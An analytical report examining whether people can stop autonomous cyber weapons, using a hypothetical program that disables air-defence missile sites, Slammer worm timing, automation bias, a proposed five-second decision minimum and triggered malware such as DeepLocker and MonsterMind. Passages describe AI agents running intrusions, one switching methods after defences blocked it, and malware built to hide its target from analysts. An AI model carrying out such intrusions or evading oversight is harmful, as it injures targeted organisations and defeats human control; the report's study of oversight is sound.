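# Whether humans can switch off autonomous weapons in cyber operations that respond in microseconds

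## What does it mean to deactivate an autonomous weapon in a cyber operation?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. This definition follows *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war. Activation is the human act that puts the weapon into operation, and an engagement is one application of force, or of a harmful cyber effect, to one target. Autonomous weapons need not be sophisticated. A landmine, which explodes when enough weight presses on it, is a crude example, and most existing autonomous weapons run on simple rules. The ICRC cites a survey that found 49 such systems, including air-defence systems that shoot down incoming missiles and drones that circle until they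 detect a radar. In each case, the person who activates the weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where.

A cyber operation uses software to break into, disrupt, damage or defend computers and networks. An autonomous cyber capability is software that carries out tasks in such an operation without real-time human control. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021) treats autonomy as a matter of degree that can vary between functions. For example, a program may spread through a network by itself but wait for a person's approval before it damages anything. The functions that matter for deactivation are selecting a target and applying the harmful effect.

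Much of this software is not a weapon. Few people would use that word for a program that finds and patches flaws, or for one that copies files. They use it most readily for software that breaks machinery, though even that use is debatable. Liivoja and Väljataga call Stuxnet, the malware that attacked an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, arguably the first highly autonomous weapon, "depending on one's definition". Software that disables equipment without breaking it is harder to classify. The ICRC's wording suggests that such software is a weapon, since it lists "neutralize" among the things a weapon may do to a target.

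Governments have done little to settle this question. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons has avoided the idea of an autonomous cyber weapon, and the US directive on autonomy in weapons exempts cyber systems. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), Kerstin Vignard of the UN's disarmament research institute wrote of "cyber operations" and avoided "cyber weapons" because the terms were so unsettled.

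In a hypothetical case, state A plans an air raid on state B. A's operators plant a program in the network that links B's radars and command post to twelve missile sites, and activate it. It does nothing for seven weeks. Its trigger, the event that makes it apply force, is a radar starting to track a large formation of aircraft. Once triggered, the program takes at most 200 microseconds (a five-thousandth of a second) to block all messages to one missile site. It moves on to another site every half hour, so that B's technicians mistake the attack for a spreading fault. Ten minutes after cutting off a site, it overwrites the software there, which disables the site until somebody rebuilds it.

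Although the figures are made up, the purpose is real. US officials say the military digitally disrupted Iranian air defences during its strikes on the country's nuclear sites (The Record, *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes*, 2026). A program with that purpose is a weapon under the ICRC's wording, and this report treats it as one.

### Approval, supervision, or neither

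A's designers could have given people one of three roles once the program was active. Under human approval ("human in the loop"), the program reports that it has reached a missile site and waits for a yes. Under human supervision ("human on the loop"), it reports and goes ahead after a set delay unless someone says no. In the third arrangement, it acts on its own, and the operators learn of it afterwards, if at all. If the operator is asleep or the message gets lost, the program still disables the missile site under supervision, but not under approval.

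Officials use these phrases more loosely. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads US Army Cyber Command, said in October 2026 that all work by its AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little prompting) was "safeguarded human-in-the-loop" (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). According to the same article, every team of agents checks in with its human team daily. A daily check is not approval in the strict sense, because it comes after the agents have acted. People at the command may well approve individual actions too, but Eubank's remarks don't make clear whether they do.

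It can also be unclear what a person is approving. Brian Hermann, who runs cyber programmes at the Pentagon's information systems agency, has described a path on which people first review each defensive rule an AI system writes and later let such rules take effect "right out of the gate". MeriTalk's *DISA Cyber Chief Sees AI Taking Over Up to 80% of Routine* also reports that he thinks the department is not ready for this at scale. Even in the first stage, a person approves a rule without reviewing each case to which the software will apply it.

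### Four things "switching off" can mean

Suppose that after the raid begins, a commander on A's side learns that a civilian airport gets its radar picture through equipment at the seventh site on the program's list. She wants to stop what is coming, and she might mean any of four things by that.

She might want to veto one engagement, sparing the seventh site while the program continues with the others. To do that, she must act before the program reaches that site, and the program must be able to accept an exception.

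She might abort the operation by calling off the whole raid and recalling the aircraft. But the weapon is only one part of the operation, and recalling the aircraft does not stop the program, which keeps cutting off a site every half hour. If she had called off the raid a week earlier, the program would have stayed in B's network with its trigger active, and a large enough exercise by B's own air force could have set it off.

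Deactivating the weapon ends its operation, so that no further engagements follow. This is the sense closest to the everyday "off switch". Unlike a gun, software can copy itself onto several machines, and if it has, the order to deactivate must reach every copy.

Finally, she might want to undo the effects. If the program has only blocked messages, stopping it may be enough, since traffic can then flow again. But deactivation doesn't restore software the program has overwritten, so B's technicians must rebuild the site unless A kept a copy of the original and has the access and willingness to put it back.

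The answers can differ at a single moment. An hour and three quarters into the attack, the program has cut off four sites and overwritten the software at all of them. It is too late to veto those engagements, and no order to the program will restore the four sites. There is still time to veto the seventh engagement, or to deactivate the program and save eight sites, if an order can get through. Anyone who claims that people can or cannot switch off such a weapon should specify which of these acts they mean.

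### What supervision needs in order to work

According to the ICRC, effective supervision requires the operator to have continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for intervening, such as a permanent communication link or physical controls. All three are necessary because an operator who doesn't know that something is wrong won't intervene, even with a working link.

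A's program does badly on the first condition. Its operators can see only what it sends out of B's network, and its designers had good reason to limit those messages because each one could help B find it. The result on time is mixed, with 200 microseconds before the first site goes down and half an hour before the next. The mechanism is the most difficult of the three conditions. Any order from A has to travel through B's network, which the program is dismantling and B's technicians may unplug at any moment, so the attack itself could cut off A's means of stopping it.

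Meeting the conditions does not guarantee a good result either. The ICRC notes that operators can trust the automation too much, lose track of its state, or shift moral responsibility onto it. Air-defence systems under human supervision have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate them. Sometimes stopping is dangerous, as when a self-driving car halts on a busy highway. In the invented case, if the commander deactivates the program after four sites while her aircraft are still over B, eight working missile sites can still fire on them.

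The ICRC built this analysis largely on civilian robotics, where owners can usually watch the machine and reach its controls. Both are harder when the weapon is software inside an opponent's network, so deactivation is, if anything, more difficult than the conditions suggest.

The ICRC suggests designing autonomous weapons so that the operator always gets an alert, and enough time to intervene, before an attack starts. Liivoja and Väljataga argue that militaries want autonomy because it lets a system outperform people in speed or precision, and that real-time human intervention is not possible in those respects. An operator who second-guessed every step, they argue, would defeat the purpose. Both positions are reasonable, and how much they conflict depends on the engagement. A defensive program that must block an intruder within milliseconds is useless if it waits for a person. A's program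 takes half an hour between sites anyway, so it could pause ten minutes before the seventh for an objection and lose very little, apart from the risk that the alert reveals it.

### Three kinds of time

Much of the argument over whether people can stop these weapons runs together three quantities that have little to do with one another.

Response time is the time from trigger to engagement. In the hypothetical case it is 200 microseconds, which is too short for a person to act.

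The operation lasts far longer than the weapon's response time. A's program sat in the network for seven weeks before its trigger, about 21 billion times its response time, and then worked for nearly six hours. Real operations also last a long time. RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, a British defence think tank's analysis of the US and Israeli operations against Iran in 2026, cites US general Dan Caine's claim that US Cyber Command kept up its effects through the first 57 hours.

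The point of no return is the moment after which stopping the weapon no longer prevents or reverses a given harm. One weapon can have several such points, because each harm has its own. If the harm is that a missile site cannot fire during the first minute of the raid, the point passes when the weapon engages the site. If the harm is the lasting loss of the site, A has ten more minutes, until the program overwrites the software. At the airport, the danger grows for as long as the controllers lack a radar picture, but it may lead to no harm if they have another radar.

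A human can stop the program if noticing the problem, deciding, and getting the order to the program take less time than remains before the point of no return. The program's response time matters only if nobody notices the problem until the trigger. If the commander learns about the airport in week three of the seven quiet weeks before the trigger, she has a month to act, even if the program responds in microseconds. But a long operation doesn't guarantee enough time to stop it. The operator may have no reason to look or no way to reach the program, and the harm may be irreversible as soon as it happens.

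### What is publicly known of use in war

Governments now talk fairly openly about cyber operations in armed conflict. In March 2026, Caine said that space and cyber operations had disrupted Iranian communications and sensor networks, according to Nextgov/FCW's *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran* (2026). President Trump has suggested that US cyber forces helped to interfere with air-defence radar in Venezuela during the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro. The aim of that interference was close to that of the invented case. But these statements describe effects, and a radar that stops working looks the same whether an operator typed a command or a program acted on its own trigger. By mid-November 2026, no public account had shown that autonomous cyber software had been used in an armed conflict.

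Autonomy in cyber operations is easier to document outside war. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which suspected Chinese state-backed hackers used its model Claude against around 30 organisations. The Decoder's *Anthropic uncovers first large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack* gives the company's estimate that the attackers automated 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. A year later Google reported what it called the first observed attack in which an AI system found and exploited vulnerabilities with no human intervention. According to Kumari in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*, the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Software ran most or all of the intrusion in both cases, but neither was an act of war, and stealing data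 from a website is very different from disabling a missile site.

Armed forces are moving in the same direction, more cautiously. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reported in October that Army Cyber Command assigns AI agents to defensive and offensive work. It also reported that the US Army was about to announce the first awards under Project Griffin, which is meant to produce agents that autonomously detect and respond to threats on the Army's networks. Vignard wrote in 2017 that automated responses in network defence were already too fast for people to observe or control in real time, though a program that drops suspicious traffic on its owner's network is not a weapon in any ordinary sense.

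The lack of a confirmed wartime case is only weak evidence that such programs don't exist. A state that has one has good reason to keep its workings secret, since a description would help opponents find the next one. The technology is not an obstacle either, because A's program needs no AI, only a list of targets and a rule for what to do when a radar detects aircraft.

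## How fast do cyber operations run, and how fast can a person step in?

The steps of a cyber operation run at very different speeds. A single computer can send an attack in microseconds, but a message takes milliseconds to cross a network. The number of machines infected by a fast worm can double in seconds, an intruder usually takes minutes to get from one machine to the next, and a whole campaign can last for months. People need about a quarter of a second to react to a signal they are waiting for, and they may need hours to understand one they didn't expect. So whether a person can intervene depends mainly on which step they want to stop.

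### Machine times, from microseconds to months

The Slammer worm, also known as Sapphire, is a well-measured example of an attack in microseconds. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and this one spread across the internet on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that an infected machine was observed sending up to 26,000 probes a second, or one every 38 microseconds. Each probe was a single 404-byte packet containing the whole worm, so each was a complete attack on the computer that received it. The average infected machine sent about 4,000 probes a second in the early phase, or one every 250 microseconds. The 200 microseconds for state A's hypothetical program is in the same range.

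Those figures exclude the time a packet takes to arrive. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a message needs about 30 milliseconds to cross an ocean 6,000 kilometres wide, and a reply needs another 30. Software that waits for replies incurs this delay each time. Code Red, a worm from 2001, opened a connection to each address it tried and attacked only after getting an answer. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) explain in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that network delay therefore limited its speed. Both Code Red and Slammer tried random addresses, but Code Red took about 37 minutes to double the number of machines it had infected, while Slammer took 8.5 seconds.

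Even Slammer spread far more slowly than it sent probes, because most probes missed vulnerable machines. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses and about 75,000 vulnerable machines, or one for every 57,000 addresses. At 4,000 probes a second, an infected machine would find a victim about every 14 seconds. Each victim then started sending probes too, so the number of infected machines would double in about 10 seconds, close to the time Moore and colleagues measured.

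Cyber operations can run in microseconds inside one computer or between computers a few kilometres apart. Operations that cross a country or have to search for their targets take longer. A's program can cut off a missile site in 200 microseconds only because it is already in B's network.

The best figures on intruders' speed come from security companies' own cases. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Often, one criminal group breaks in and hands its access to another. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the original infection, leaving little for a person to do at the hand-off.

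The usual measure of an intruder's speed is breakout time, the time it takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds. The average a year earlier was 48 minutes, according to Expansión's *Los ciberdelincuentes ya usan IA y pueden requerir solo 27 segundos* (2026). The same article explains that the average covers only incidents in which CrowdStrike saw the intruder move to another machine, and that the company did not specifically attribute the 27-second case to AI. The average is therefore not a forecast for any particular victim. CrowdStrike sells protection against fast intruders, which is a reason to treat its figures with some care.

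Other measured attacks also took minutes. In 27 cases that the company Elastic confirmed, attackers logged in with stolen passwords an average of eight minutes after infecting a computer (Help Net Security, *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in*, 2026). A later CrowdStrike report (2026) describes a criminal group that stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account.

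AI agents make these measures harder to use. Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete*, describes an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation in which the network's defences blocked an agent's first attempt, and the agent switched to a different method 29 seconds later. Within another 17 minutes it had extracted five scrambled passwords from the server that controls logins. Twenty-nine seconds is slow for software, but quick for a person working out why an attack failed and choosing another. CrowdStrike is now moving away from breakout time, and Columbus finds no agreement on what should replace it.

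Whole campaigns take much longer. Kutscher reports that intruders stayed in a network for a median of 14 days before someone detected them, and 122 days in espionage cases. Some intruders who used a backdoor named BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days. These long stays give people more time to act, but they also show how long people can fail to notice an intruder. Many organisations keep activity logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find such an intruder, they may have deleted the record of how it got in.

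### The arithmetic of Slammer

Slammer is the clearest case of software spreading faster than people could respond. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. Starting from one machine at that pace, the worm would have grown as follows.

| Time since release | Doublings | Infected machines |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 3.5 | 12 |
| 1 minute | 7 | 130 |
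| 1 minute 25 seconds | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 minutes | 14 | 18,000 |
| 2 minutes 18 seconds | 16.2 | 75,000 |

The error of a second either way puts the last line between two minutes and two and a half. In reality, growth slowed towards the end because more probes hit machines that were already infected and the worm's traffic clogged the networks. The worm reached its peak of 55 million probes a second in under three minutes and infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten. Moore and colleagues counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and consider this a lower bound.

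The table also shows why nobody could have caught the worm early. After 30 seconds, a dozen machines were together sending perhaps 50,000 probes a second across the entire internet. An administrator in charge of 65,000 addresses would have seen less than one probe a second. By the time the traffic was obvious, the worm had only a few doublings left.

People responded quickly by ordinary standards, and many sites were blocking the worm's packets within an hour. This relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because Slammer had reached almost every machine it could infect long before the earliest blocking began. Slammer was also easy to block, because its packets were easy to recognise and went to a port (a numbered entry point on a computer) that little important traffic used. If it had used the port for web pages, blocking that port might have done more damage than the worm did.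 Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms must be automatic because "there is no conceivable way for system administrators to respond" in time.

Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but it flooded networks, which caused flight cancellations and knocked out cash machines. It also wasn't a case of someone trying to recall a weapon. The people who failed to stop it were its victims, who had to work out what was happening from scattered traffic. Whoever released it already knew what it was, but to stop it after one minute they would have had to reach about 130 machines at random addresses, and twice as many 8.5 seconds later.

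People had months in which they could have stopped it. A researcher had found the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft released a patch before the flaw became public. Administrators who installed the patch during those months protected their machines without having to react quickly.

### How long a person needs

In the simplest laboratory test of reaction time, a person takes about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on. The average machine infected with Slammer sent a thousand probes in that time. If there are several lights, each with its own button, the person takes perhaps half a second, and longer as the number of choices grows. Both times are best cases, because the person is waiting for the signal and already knows what it means.

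Understanding a situation takes longer. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, has collected some of the evidence to support a proposal for a legal minimum decision time. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* divides situational awareness into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Each stage depends on the one before. From research on drivers who take back control of an automated car, ARI concludes that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness. Their understanding improves with more time, but the gains shrink after about seven seconds.

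Those numbers are probably far too low for cyber operations. A driver who looks up sees a familiar scene of road and cars, while an operator who gets an alert from a program in a foreign network may see one line of text about a machine that nobody on the team has ever worked with. Moore and colleagues estimated that if Slammer had spread for ten minutes and then gone quiet, people would probably have needed hours or days just to identify the attack. A weapon's operator starts with more knowledge because they know what they launched, but they may know very little about what it has encountered.

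The operator can also see only what the software shows. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) describes the interface as what operators use to monitor a weapon and, if necessary, override or deactivate it. When the operator is far away, the interface is also their only sensory connection to the machine. An air-defence crew can sometimes check the display by looking outside, but A's operators cannot.

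Then somebody needs the authority to stop the weapon. How long this takes depends on the chain of command, so there is no standard figure. If the operator has standing permission to stop the program, it takes no time. If the operator has to wake a general, who then consults a lawyer, it could take an hour. This is the easiest human delay to shorten in advance, and if nobody does, it may well be the longest.

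### When a veto can succeed

Section 1 gave the condition for stopping a weapon in time. Broken into steps, it is:

**time to notice + understand + decide + send the order + have it take effect < time to the point of no return**

The clock starts at the first sign of the problem. "Decide" includes getting authority, and "take effect" covers the time between the order's arrival and the weapon stopping. A program that checks for orders once an hour, for example, may keep working for an hour after its owner tells it to stop. The sum assumes that the steps happen one after another, as they usually do, although good preparation can reduce some of them to almost nothing. The same condition applies to deactivation, where the point of no return is the moment after which the operator can no longer prevent the harm in question.

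The table below applies the condition to three cases: A's program blocking its first missile site, Slammer reaching 1,000 machines, and A's program overwriting the software at a site it has already blocked. The human times are invented but mostly generous.

| Step | First site blocked | Slammer at 1,000 machines | Software overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0.25 s | 60 s | 60 s |
| Understand | 0 | 30 s | 180 s |
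| Decide, with authority | 0 | 10 s | 240 s |
| Send the order | 0.005 s | 60 s | 1 s |
| Take effect | 0 | 0 | 60 s |
| Total | 0.255 s | 160 s | 541 s |
| Time available | 0.0002 s | 85 s | 600 s |
| In time? | No | No | Yes, by a minute |

For the first missile site, an operator who is watching the screen with a finger on the button, and has already decided to press it without thinking, is still more than a thousand times too slow. Training cannot make a person fast enough.

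An alert administrator might have spotted Slammer's eight or so strange probes a second at the one-minute mark and reacted within half a minute, but that person controls only one network. Holding the worm to 1,000 machines would have meant persuading network operators all over the world to block it in the remaining 25 seconds, so even the 60 seconds in the table is far too optimistic.

When the program is about to overwrite a site's software, a person can stop it in time, but the margin depends almost entirely on how quickly the commander decides. If the commander takes six minutes to give permission instead of four, the order arrives too late. This assumes the order can reach the program.

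A security team that takes ten minutes from first alert to cutting off an intruder would beat CrowdStrike's average breakout time of 29 minutes, but not the record of 27 seconds. Those two figures aren't enough to tell how often the team would succeed, which depends on the full spread of breakout times.

Replacing the person with a computer removes the reaction time, but the signal still takes time to travel. In 100 microseconds, light in fibre travels about 20 kilometres. If an attack does its harm within 100 microseconds of its trigger, an off-switch further away than that cannot stop it in time, even if the switch responds instantly. If the switch first has to receive a report from the weapon, the signal must travel both ways and the limit drops to 10 kilometres. Real networks are slower, since the equipment along the route adds delays and cables rarely run straight. For A's program, with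 its 200 microseconds, the limits are 40 and 20 kilometres, and A's headquarters is almost certainly further away.

This limit applies only to signals sent after the trigger, and for A's program it matters only for the first engagement. A stopping rule can prevent that engagement only if it is already next to the weapon, for example as a circuit breaker in the weapon's own code.

### Does a supervisor with enough time decide for themselves?

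Even with plenty of time, a person may add nothing because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output and disregard information that contradicts it. In a longer policy paper, ARI argues that this bias leads supervisors to approve what the machine recommends without really deciding anything. It cites research on time-critical decision aids that found the bias grows as the available time shrinks. If so, a short deadline leaves people less time to think and also makes them less inclined to use it.

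But having lots of time can make operators complacent. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021) lists conditions that cause this: long periods of stable operation with few critical decisions, monotony, fatigue and boredom. Watching A's program do nothing for seven weeks fits that description. People who only monitor a system also get fewer chances to learn how it behaves, so they are less able to step in when it fails. By the time the radar detects the aircraft, the operator may have confirmed "no change" several hundred times.

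Neither ARI nor Cowen and Williams reports how often supervisors accept a wrong recommendation, or how much time pressure changes that rate. They rely on cited research and accidents, which are stronger evidence that automation bias is real than that supervision "collapses", as ARI puts it. A supervisor who catches half of a weapon's errors is a poor safeguard, but still much better than none.

The accidents ARI relies on most involve Patriot, a US Army system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. ARI draws its account from *Patriot Wars*, a 2017 report by John Hawley. In the Tornado case, the operator had less than ten seconds between detecting the aircraft and the missile hitting it. ARI argues that with so little time, it hardly mattered whether the system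 was in automatic or manual mode.

After that accident the Army tried to put people back in control by keeping the launchers on standby, so that the system couldn't fire until somebody took a deliberate step. Before the F/A-18 was shot down, the officer in charge ordered the launchers to be made ready. He meant this only as preparation, but once they were ready, the system engaged automatically. According to Hawley, the officer either didn't know this would happen or didn't remember it in the heat of the moment.

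ARI rightly presents both cases as failures of human supervision, but the supervision failed for different reasons. The Tornado crew's deaths fit the veto condition well, because the operator had too little time to understand and decide. More time might not have saved the F/A-18's pilot, because the officer removed a working safeguard after misjudging what his order would do. He needed a better understanding of the system or a control that did what he expected. For this reason, Puscas stresses both usable interfaces and training, and warns that both get harder as weapons gain more autonomy.

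Two accidents also can't show how often supervisors fail, because accident records leave out cases where an operator correctly stopped a bad engagement. To estimate a failure rate, we would need to know how many wrong recommendations operators received and how many they rejected.

Cowen and Williams recommend "management by consent" (human approval) over "management by exception" (human supervision) because, they argue, people who have to agree to each step stay engaged. They also want the operator to critique the machine's plan and consider alternatives before agreeing. They make an exception when there is almost no time left. Consent may not prevent boredom, since an operator who has clicked yes 500 times may click it again without reading. Showing the machine's reasoning on a dashboard may help, but Puscas notes that this adds complexity, which can weaken control.

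Automation bias may well be worse in cyber operations than in air defence. An air-defence operator who doubts the system can check whether a friendly aircraft is due in the area, or ask another unit what its radar shows. If A's program reports that the seventh site is purely military, A's operators may have nothing to check that against, because the program is their only source inside that part of B's network, so it would be understandable for them to trust it.

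Cowen and Williams suggest using simulated critical events to keep operators alert. To test whether operators are really making the decisions, an armed force could include wrong recommendations in these simulations and count how many the operators reject. If they reject almost none, they are not really deciding, however many minutes they have.

### The proposal for a five-second minimum

ARI wants the US Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, provided they notified Congress. The rule would not cover defences that have to act almost instantly, such as vehicle-mounted systems that destroy incoming rockets within milliseconds. It would mainly apply to attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft when there is time to wait.

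Five seconds is roughly the middle of the three to seven seconds drivers take to regain awareness. ARI also cites combat research in which delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made people significantly worse at telling friend from foe, and it treats this as a sign that waiting too long is harmful. The inference is weak, because working from a map that is ten seconds old is a different problem from spending ten seconds thinking about a current one.

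A more serious problem with the five-second minimum is that ARI also argues that the Patriot operator in the Tornado case, who had just under ten seconds, had too little time to override the system. The two periods aren't quite comparable, since the Patriot figure runs from detection to impact, while the proposed five seconds would begin with a recommendation. But a five-second minimum clearly wouldn't guarantee a real decision. ARI accepts this and calls the minimum a precondition for oversight, one that armed forces could raise when civilians are close by or the harm is hard to reverse.

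The main objection is that waiting gives up tempo, the advantage of acting faster than an opponent. ARI acknowledges that if China or Russia fields weapons that fire at machine speed, an American weapon that waits five seconds will be at a disadvantage. It answers that US systems already operate with communication delays, and that fast air-defence systems such as Patriot and the Navy's Aegis still leave people a few seconds to intervene. These examples show that some delay is tolerable, but not that five more seconds would be, particularly if the opponent has no such rule. Neither side could easily check whether the other was following a rule like this, because a pause in software is invisible from outside.

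A five-second pause matters far more in some cyber operations than in others. A's program waits half an hour between missile sites, so the pause would lengthen that wait by less than 0.3 percent. Against an intruder who needs 27 seconds to reach a second machine, a defender who waits five seconds loses almost a fifth of the available time. An AI agent that had to pause before each of 200 successive steps would lose nearly 17 minutes. The tempo objection is therefore strongest when defending one's own network, where the typical response is to block some traffic and the harm is usually small. It is weak for a planned attack on an air-defence network, because the attacker chooses when to begin.

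As written, ARI's rule wouldn't apply to most cyber operations because it covers only lethal engagements. A's program doesn't directly kill anyone when it blocks a missile site's messages, even if an airliner later crashes for lack of radar. Congress could widen the wording to cover any serious harm. But five seconds would help A's operators only if the program alerted them and they could reach it within that time.

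The number of engagements is a bigger problem than their speed. A minimum pause delays each engagement but doesn't limit how many can be waiting at once. If the Slammer worm had held every probe for five seconds before sending it, an average infected machine would have had 20,000 probes waiting for review at any moment. The worm's doubling time would have risen only from 8.5 seconds to about 11.5, and it would have reached 75,000 machines in roughly three minutes instead of two and a quarter.

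Modern attacks can produce similar numbers. CrowdStrike describes a campaign that abused access to AI models and generated nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. A person spending five seconds on each would need more than eleven days without sleep. For software that acts at this rate, a cap on the number of engagements per hour would help the supervisor more than a longer pause before each one.

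## What sets the weapon off, and when does a human last decide?

A's operators set their program to attack when a radar started tracking a large formation of aircraft, so once they activated it, the timing depended on events in B's network. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) treats this way of working as the defining feature of an autonomous weapon. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure something in its surroundings, such as heat, movement or weight, and it applies force when the measurements match a target profile. A target profile is a general description of what the weapon should hit, such as the shape, speed and radar signature of one type of military vehicle.

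Anything that fits the profile can set the weapon off, including things its designers never considered, so the user can't be sure what it will hit, when or where. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, call this a core problem with autonomous weapons because it makes the consequences of using them hard to predict.

For software, a sensor can be any data the program can read, such as files, network traffic or a camera image. The profile can also be very narrow, which leaves the user with fewer unknowns. A's operators know all twelve missile sites by name, but not when the program will act. Nobody told them, however, that equipment at the seventh site also serves a civilian airport. The profile contains nothing about airports, so the program could find a perfect match there and still do harm that nobody wanted.

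The table below compares five triggers. The "last necessary decision" is the last human decision without which the engagement would not happen. People may be able to step in later, but the weapon can engage without their further approval. The table assumes that an order can reach the weapon.

| Trigger | Last necessary decision | What the person knows then | Time left after it | What a veto can still prevent | What deactivation can still prevent |
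|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's command | Sending the command for each effect | The target, the moment and the latest reports | Milliseconds | Nothing, once the command has gone | Any later effect |
| Clock | Setting the time | The moment, and the targets if listed | The whole countdown | Any engagement, until minutes before the set time | The whole attack, until minutes before the set time |
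| Condition on the target machine | Activating the weapon | The profile, but not the moment | Unknown, from seconds to months | Any engagement before the trigger, and later ones if they are far enough apart | The whole attack before the trigger, and later engagements after it |
| Incoming attack | Switching the system on | What counts as an attack, but not who will attack or when | Unknown until an attack comes, then a fraction of a second | Almost nothing | Responses to later attacks |
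| Step chosen by an AI agent | Setting the goal and permissions | The goal, but not the steps | Often seconds or minutes per step | Steps that somebody reads and understands in time | Steps the agent has not yet taken |

### A command or a clock

If an operator has to send a separate command to block each missile site, the program is not an autonomous weapon in the ICRC's sense, because a person selects the target and the timing. The program may need only 200 microseconds to do its work, but that time comes after the operator's decision, so she can still spend an hour deciding. She can't cancel the command after sending it, because it crosses an ocean in about 30 milliseconds and a second message sent a moment later would arrive too late.

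Sometimes people decide at several points. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* gives the example of an operator who draws the area a group of drones should search, then confirms a target they have found, and finally authorises them to fire. She knows the most when she makes the last decision. If she only drew the area, her last decision would come before anyone had seen a target.

Requiring human approval can also give people less control than it appears to. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, distinguish five levels of control, from people deliberating about a specific target to programs that attack without human involvement. They argue that when an air-defence system runs at machine speed, human approval becomes "a de facto time-restricted veto". The crew formally has to agree, but it has so little time that in practice it can only object or go along. The incoming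 missile creates this time pressure, so the pressure should be much weaker for an attacker like A, who chooses when to begin. A could still create time pressure by tying each command to its aircraft's flight schedule.

When a clock sets off the weapon, the last decision a human must make comes earlier, when someone sets the time. Suppose A's program is set to block all twelve sites at 2 a.m. on a certain date. This is more like a bomb with a delayed fuse than an autonomous weapon, because the program doesn't match anything to a profile. It would be autonomous if, at 2 a.m., it searched B's network and blocked whatever looked like part of an air-defence system.

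The operators don't know what will have changed by 2 a.m., but they know the deadline, so they can schedule a final check. In Section 2's third example, stopping the program took about nine minutes from the first sign of trouble. At that speed, news about the airport that arrives at 1:50 leaves just enough time to call off the attack.

### A condition on the target machine

A condition gives no such deadline, and it can be very specific. IBM Research built *DeepLocker* (2018) as a proof of concept, to learn what attackers might do with AI. The researchers hid well-known ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, inside a harmless application. A neural network, a program that learns to recognise patterns from examples, could identify the intended victim by face, voice, location or features of the computer. The ransomware stayed locked until there was a match.

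IBM describes the malware as acting "as soon as the AI model identifies the target". According to Trend Micro's *Foreseeing a New Era*, the trigger in the demonstration was the victim looking directly at the device. Stuxnet checked for a particular kind of industrial control software.

DeepLocker's profile can describe a single person, so the attacker knows exactly who the target is. But the victim unknowingly determines when the attack starts, and the last necessary human decision is the attacker's choice to release the software. The victim is also badly placed to stop it, because IBM Research designed DeepLocker so that even an analyst who captured the application would find it extremely hard to recover the payload or identify the target. Until the payload is triggered, the attacker may be the only person who knows there is an attack to stop.

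The attacker doesn't know the deadline, but this matters little if stopping the program takes much less time than the average wait for the trigger. Suppose the trigger is equally likely to come at any moment, with an average wait of seven weeks. At some unrelated moment before it comes, the attacker discovers a reason to stop the program. If stopping it takes nine minutes, the chance that the trigger comes first is about 1 in 7,800. If the program checks for orders only once a day, the chance is still no more than about 2 percent.

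These odds depend heavily on the timing of the discovery being unrelated to the raid. In the hypothetical case, the raid sets off the program, and the commander learns about the airport only after the raid has begun. This could plausibly happen in practice, because people examine a weapon's targets most closely when they are about to use it. An armed force that checks the targets in the quiet weeks beforehand gets something like the good odds, but one that waits until the day of the raid may have no time to stop the program.

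### An incoming attack

An attack on a network can set off the system that defends it. The best-known example is MonsterMind, a program that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic spying, was allegedly developing in 2014. According to the magazine's description, reproduced in *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (Schneier, 2014), the software would constantly monitor traffic for patterns that indicated known or suspected attacks. When it found one, it would block the attack, as older systems did, and also strike back with no human involvement.

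The account comes from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor who had leaked many of the agency's secret documents the year before. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* describes the system as "in the works" and says the NSA declined to discuss specifics. Zetter (2014), in Wired, called the details scant. SecurityWeek attributed the story to a leaked document, and the other reports to interviews with Snowden. The coverage is good evidence that Snowden described such a system, but much weaker evidence that the NSA was building one that worked as he said.

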